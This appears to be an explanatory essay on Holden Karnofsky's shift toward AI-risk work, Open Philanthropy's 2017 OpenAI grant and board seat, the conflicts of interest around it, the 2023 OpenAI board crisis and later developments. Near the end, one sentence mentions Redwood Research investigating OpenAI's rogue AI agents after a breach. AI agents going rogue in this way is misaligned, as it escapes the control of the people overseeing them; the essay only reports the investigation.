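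Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He worried that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that by then its designers might use methods that made today's safety research irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because of the 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. If it does, it is more likely to resemble current systems, so current research is most likely to help in the scenario where it is needed soonest. He had also learned of technical problems, such as the tampered sensor, that researchers could start on straight away.

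He still thought a funder could easily do harm. Publicity might lead to exaggerated news stories, then to premature regulation, and finally to AI researchers refusing to discuss the risks. There were also few grants ready to make, so the programme would take a lot of staff time before it could spend much money.

### Building a field

Karnofsky did not want to bet on one technical plan, because nobody could say what transformative AI would look like. He wanted hundreds or thousands of people to have spent their careers studying what could go wrong before anything did. A new field has trouble attracting people because professors already have specialities and students avoid fields without professors. Field building means funding professors and students at the same time, along with fellowships and conferences.

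Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked at earlier efforts to grow new fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods and that these often worked. Karnofsky gave Wiblin the example of geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants in American geriatrics, worth $451 million. It paid for research centres and training, and worked with its grantees to get questions about old people into medical licensing exams, so that medical schools had a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford's work. But AI safety had much less to build on than geriatrics, which had millions of patients and already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when Hartford began.

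Bioethics, which Muehlhauser studied more closely, is a better match. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Foundations and other funders had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on the new field by the end of the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts, the bioethicists were ready and shaped important early laws and rulings. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course. Karnofsky hoped for something similar in AI, with experts in place before governments suddenly needed them. Muehlhauser thought the funders of bioethics had also been lucky, and noted that people still debate whether the change was for the better.

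He found warnings in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines). Supporters of both went to the media before they had done much science, and they dismissed the scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists even changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining.

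Karnofsky tells Wiblin that hype made such topics "impossible to work on in academia". Muehlhauser was far less sure, writing that doubts about whether the ideas could work at all might fully explain the slow growth. Putting science before publicity is still sensible advice, but these two cases are weak evidence for it.

### The research and the three jobs

Karnofsky wanted more leading AI researchers to work on two technical problems. One was how to give an AI a goal that people can recognise but can't define. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, another AI laboratory, had taught a system to do a backflip by having people judge its attempts, without anyone defining a backflip. The other problem was adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI. Someone can alter a picture of a dog so that an AI classifies it as an ostrich with complete confidence, even though it still looks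 like a dog to a person. Karnofsky worried that a powerful system could fail as badly in an unfamiliar situation. Open Philanthropy was funding professors to work on such problems and choosing its first AI fellows from more junior researchers.

To address the risk of AI being misused, Karnofsky wanted people who knew international politics to work out what would happen if AI suddenly gave some countries much better technology than others, and what agreements made in advance might help.

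The three specialist jobs followed from these gaps. One specialist would compare the technical research programmes, since the researchers were too busy with their own work to judge everyone else's. Another would study policy and international strategy. The third would become an expert on timelines, meaning when AI will be able to do particular things.

The timelines job surprised Wiblin, because he thought the question might be too uncertain for more work to help. Karnofsky replied that hardly anyone had tried. The people who answer surveys spend their days improving today's systems, which is a different skill from forecasting. Few people had studied how much computing power the brain uses, for instance, and the best analysis he knew of was informal work done in people's spare time. He wanted a specialist whose 10% forecasts would come true about 10% of the time, and did not expect them to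 name a year.

Two years before the interview, Karnofsky had written that the foundation had tried to examine the question from every angle it could. He told Wiblin that he did not think it had "done a wonderful job". The foundation had made AI a priority based on an estimate, and it was still looking for someone to check that estimate.

### How did Karnofsky change his mind?

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people connected with the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He found the subject fascinating. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that it was a shame so many people laughed off the risk, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

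In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his main objections was that the Institute assumed a powerful AI would be an "agent" that acts on its own to reach a goal. He thought it might instead be a "tool", like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. He also thought the Institute had achieved little and lacked support from experts. Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute at the time, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the Institute had not clearly answered them.

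The lack of expert support mattered most to Karnofsky. As he explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that they must have good counter-arguments they weren't bothering to publish. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no such arguments, and that they weren't interested in the subject or were afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it.

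Karnofsky then skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought it made much the same case as the Institute. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem in giving AI the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

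Wiblin finds this reassuring, since Karnofsky clearly did not start out wanting to believe in AI risk. This is fair, but Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruism was rising over the same years, and he wrote that each change had helped to cause the other. His closest advisers on AI also came from that movement, so his conversion is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. He tells Wiblin that his change of mind about AI risk was not subtle, but was not quite a 180-degree turn either, and that he still disagrees with MIRI on some of the points he criticised.

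### When should a funder side with the minority?

Karnofsky thinks funders should be contrarian when the expert who makes the most sense is a contrarian. In his view, it is a bad time to be contrarian when every expert disagrees with them and they know of nobody equally well informed who agrees. The contrarian view should also matter a great deal, and there should be a decent explanation of why other people might reject it even if it were true.

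Wiblin objects that such explanations are too easy to find, since people with odd views always have a story about why everyone else is deluded. Karnofsky agrees that a story is never enough and calls this a dangerous way to reason. He tries to work out in some detail what each kind of institution does well, so he can predict which questions nobody will answer.

Karnofsky argues that academia rewards new ideas and methods much more than gathering existing studies, checking them and working out what they mean for a decision. David Roodman did the latter for Open Philanthropy with research on prison and crime. He tried to reproduce the best studies, found fatal flaws in about half, and concluded that the United States could imprison somewhat fewer people with no expected effect on crime. Several journals rejected the paper, which Karnofsky puts down to its lack of a new method or theory. He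 thinks forecasting AI has the same problem, because the answer matters but finding it does little for an academic's reputation.

Wiblin points out that academics publish plenty of practical studies, such as those on whether chocolate prevents cancer. Karnofsky replies that this work has low prestige and is often poor, and that good reviews of it are even rarer than good studies.

His account plausibly explains why few academics had studied AI risk, but it can't show that the risk is real. The rule also depends on who counts as an expert. In 2012 Karnofsky thought AI researchers were the experts, so the rule implied that he should stay away. Once he decided that no field had the expertise, he could give more weight to the people who had thought about the question longest, and most of them were worried. But people who think about an unusual danger for years are often those who found it convincing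 to begin with.

### Can anyone tell yet whether the forecast was right?

The 20-year period in Karnofsky's 2016 essay ends in May 2036, so a little over half of it has passed as of late 2026. Even after it ends, one outcome won't show whether 10% was the right probability.

If transformative AI arrives in time, that would be strong evidence against the people who dismissed the idea, because it is ten times as likely if the chance was 10% as if it was 1%. It would also suggest that Karnofsky's figure was too low, because it is five times as likely again if the chance was 50%. If AI doesn't arrive in time, we would learn little about whether the chance was 10% or 1%, because that outcome was 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second. Karnofsky also said "at least 10%", which leaves room for much higher odds.

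A fairer test would use many forecasts and count how often the events he called 10% likely happened. His essay contains only a few besides the one about AI. In one of them, he gave a chance of 5% or less that a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer would reach the market within the same 20 years.

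## Why did Open Philanthropy give OpenAI $30 million, and what came of it?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. This was about three quarters of the $40 million it recommended for AI work that year. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was trying to build advanced AI and could spend the money as it liked. Karnofsky joined its board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

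Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the $30 million as a grant, although the notes for the 2018 episode use the word "invested". It got a board seat in return, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it got no claim on future profits.

That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI, although MIRI had worried about AI risk for far longer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), this was a big increase on the $500,000 of the year before. A respected machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall.

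### What was the board seat for?

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed the larger partnership in response. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on the grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and less from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, basic research and serious study of future policy problems.

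In Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky says he wanted influence at a lab because field building needs attractive jobs as well as grants, and the jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were among the most desirable in AI. If those labs took safety seriously, young researchers would see safety as a respectable career. He also expected that people would turn to the leading labs for advice if transformative AI seemed close.

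Philanthropists could rarely buy that kind of influence, because most industry labs didn't need their money. OpenAI ran the same sort of large experiments as those labs but was a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity".

OpenAI's founders had stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

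Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant partly by the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If it did, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. The foundation also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with a leading lab would help it react to whatever happened.

The seat didn't have to achieve much to be worth the price. By the arithmetic used for the whole AI programme, the grant would do as much good as health programmes if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by slightly less than one in a million. Raising the chance by the same amount would do as much harm, so whether the grant made AI safer or more dangerous mattered much more than its price.

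### What Karnofsky would say in 2018

When Wiblin asks Karnofsky whether he has made a useful contribution on the board, Karnofsky declines to separate his own work from OpenAI's, because he doesn't think a director should describe internal conversations. He says that OpenAI's leaders are passionately committed to safety, that they have had "plenty of disagreements" with Open Philanthropy about what this means, and that he feels optimistic.

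Karnofsky also says Open Philanthropy will be happy to renew the grant if OpenAI is on track to focus on safety and do everything it can to improve it, and will stop funding OpenAI otherwise. He says he doesn't care whether Open Philanthropy's own influence is the reason OpenAI is on track.

This is a sensible way to decide whom to support, but it can't show whether the board seat was worth having, because OpenAI might have taken safety just as seriously without Karnofsky. The foundation had also written on the grant page that it planned to ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences" to OpenAI's activities.

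### Housemates and a fiancée

Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. He and Wiblin don't mention any of this when they discuss the grant.

The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that best fitted its criteria, so its opinion of OpenAI may have come partly from OpenAI's own staff.

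In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky had defended taking advice from friends and housemates as long as staff followed certain safeguards. Open Philanthropy followed some of them here by disclosing the ties and talking to other AI labs and to safety organisations. But it did not say whether anyone without personal ties to OpenAI had led the assessment.

The OpenAI grant was a harder case than the one in the essay. Karnofsky was normally one of the two people who approved grants, and this one put him on the board of a company where his future brother-in-law worked. Outsiders had little way to check whether the judgements behind it were sound.

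### Did the grant buy endorsement or speed?

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected within weeks. OpenAI's founders had promised it about $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy's grant was only 3% of that. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI would not give up a board seat for so little unless it was getting something else. He thought it was getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement, since other donors and researchers might take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work on AI safety.

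One commenter replied that OpenAI had famous founders and plenty of talent and didn't need anyone's approval. Another pointed out that the billion was only a pledge, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the money OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand an organisation he thought increased the risk.

Later figures support the second commenter. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, gave $38 million according to KTVU's *Live updates*, or roughly $44 million according to The Next Web. The foundation's $30 million grant was at least two thirds of Musk's total, so it is hard to dismiss as a token payment.

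Hoffman's point about endorsement is still reasonable, because Open Philanthropy had worried about the same thing. It gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 partly because a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended.

Critics also say that the grant helped speed up AI, leaving less time to prepare for it. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway. It was already more than a year old, and without the grant it would probably have turned to investors sooner. This rebuts the claim that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but not the weaker claim that OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms without the grant. Open Philanthropy's endorsement may also have mattered more than the money if it encouraged talented people who worried about AI to work there.

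Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, but thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents. He guessed that if OpenAI did not exist, another company would be doing similar work with less interest in the risks. He called the question "highly debatable" and added that the grant was a separate matter, since much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

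This defence depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. If his influence was small, the argument that someone else would have built the same AI only shows that the grant did little harm.

### What happened to the seat?

Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Musk left in February 2018, a week before the podcast episode came out. Loeber lists four remaining directors: Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. By mid-2021 the board had nine directors, so Karnofsky's share of the votes had fallen from one in four to one in nine.

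Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review when the three-year grant ended in 2020. There is no sign that it renewed the grant. It did give MIRI more money, about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, with her brother Dario. Open Philanthropy had disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to the Amodeis in 2017.

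That September, OpenAI (2021) had announced that Helen Toner was joining the board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. A reader replied under the timeline that the agreement over the seat had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but not forced OpenAI to accept her.

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. In a statement reported by Futurism, she wrote that the decision to fire Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down.

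Loeber blames the crisis partly on conflicts of interest. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also had ties to Anthropic. But Sutskever also voted to remove Altman, and Loeber does not list him among the directors with conflicts. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

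Open Philanthropy had no vote in any of this. Still, the episode is a warning to anyone who hopes to make a lab safer through its board, because the directors' formal power to dismiss Altman was not enough to keep him out.

OpenAI has also changed its structure. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, which pursues a public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns a significant share of it. Musk sued, arguing that his donations required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, but in 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims. By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so a donor giving $10 million a year would be very unlikely to get a board seat now.

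Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 and sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. His role is much like the one Karnofsky took on in 2017, though Christiano is a technical expert and OpenAI is far more powerful now.

### Karnofsky goes to Anthropic

In March 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to explore working directly on AI safety, as Wiblin explained in a later episode transcribed on Podchaser. He left the foundation for good in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his 2016 post about when to give. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

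Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that the company had not announced the hiring, and that the hiring added another family connection, since Daniela Amodei was Anthropic's president and Dario its chief executive. Karnofsky works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own commitments for managing AI risk, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

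Karnofsky's case for working at a leading lab has changed little since 2018. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argues that such a company can develop cheap safety measures that others can copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. In 2018 he hoped OpenAI would set an example in much the same way.

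Karnofsky later built his career on the theory behind the OpenAI grant, which makes it less likely that he defended the grant only because it was his own decision. But he now has a professional and family interest in the theory being true.

### The foundation's own questions

Open Philanthropy's grant page listed three questions for judging the partnership. One was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading AI research groups. It clearly is, and this prediction has held up better than the others behind the grant. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for making it in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

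Another was how well the foundation and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the risks of AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, and in 2018 Karnofsky was optimistic. By the end of 2023 Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had helped to fire OpenAI's chief executive because she didn't think the board could supervise the company properly. Her experience on the board is a reason to doubt Karnofsky's optimism, although she wasn't speaking for the foundation and supervision is a different issue from the risks of AI.

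The remaining question, and the most important one, was whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or the foundation's own thinking. There isn't enough on the public record to answer it. Defenders say that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns on the board and that his presence led to improvements, but that they can't give details because of confidentiality.

OpenAI did important safety work while Karnofsky was a director. For example, Christiano contributed to early research on training AI with human feedback, the method used in the backflip experiment. But he already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so his research is weak evidence that Karnofsky's board seat changed anything.

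The grant can't yet count as a hit, although it hasn't clearly failed. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI would be powerful, but nobody has shown publicly that a board seat gave the foundation much influence over how OpenAI used that power.

### Shares for malaria nets

The foundation, now Coefficient Giving, also funds outside scrutiny of OpenAI through Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue AI agents after a breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. If so, many AI safety donors may soon be people whose wealth comes from the companies they worry about.

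Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies for the good they might do. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these investments can give it shares. On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately donate any such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, and keep no financial interest in the companies. It may choose other recipients later. The Against Malaria Foundation welcomed the promise in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

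The policy gives Coefficient Giving less financial reason to go easy on a company it partly owns. It would have made no difference to the OpenAI grant, because the foundation received no shares and the conflicts of interest came from friendship, shared housing and an engagement.
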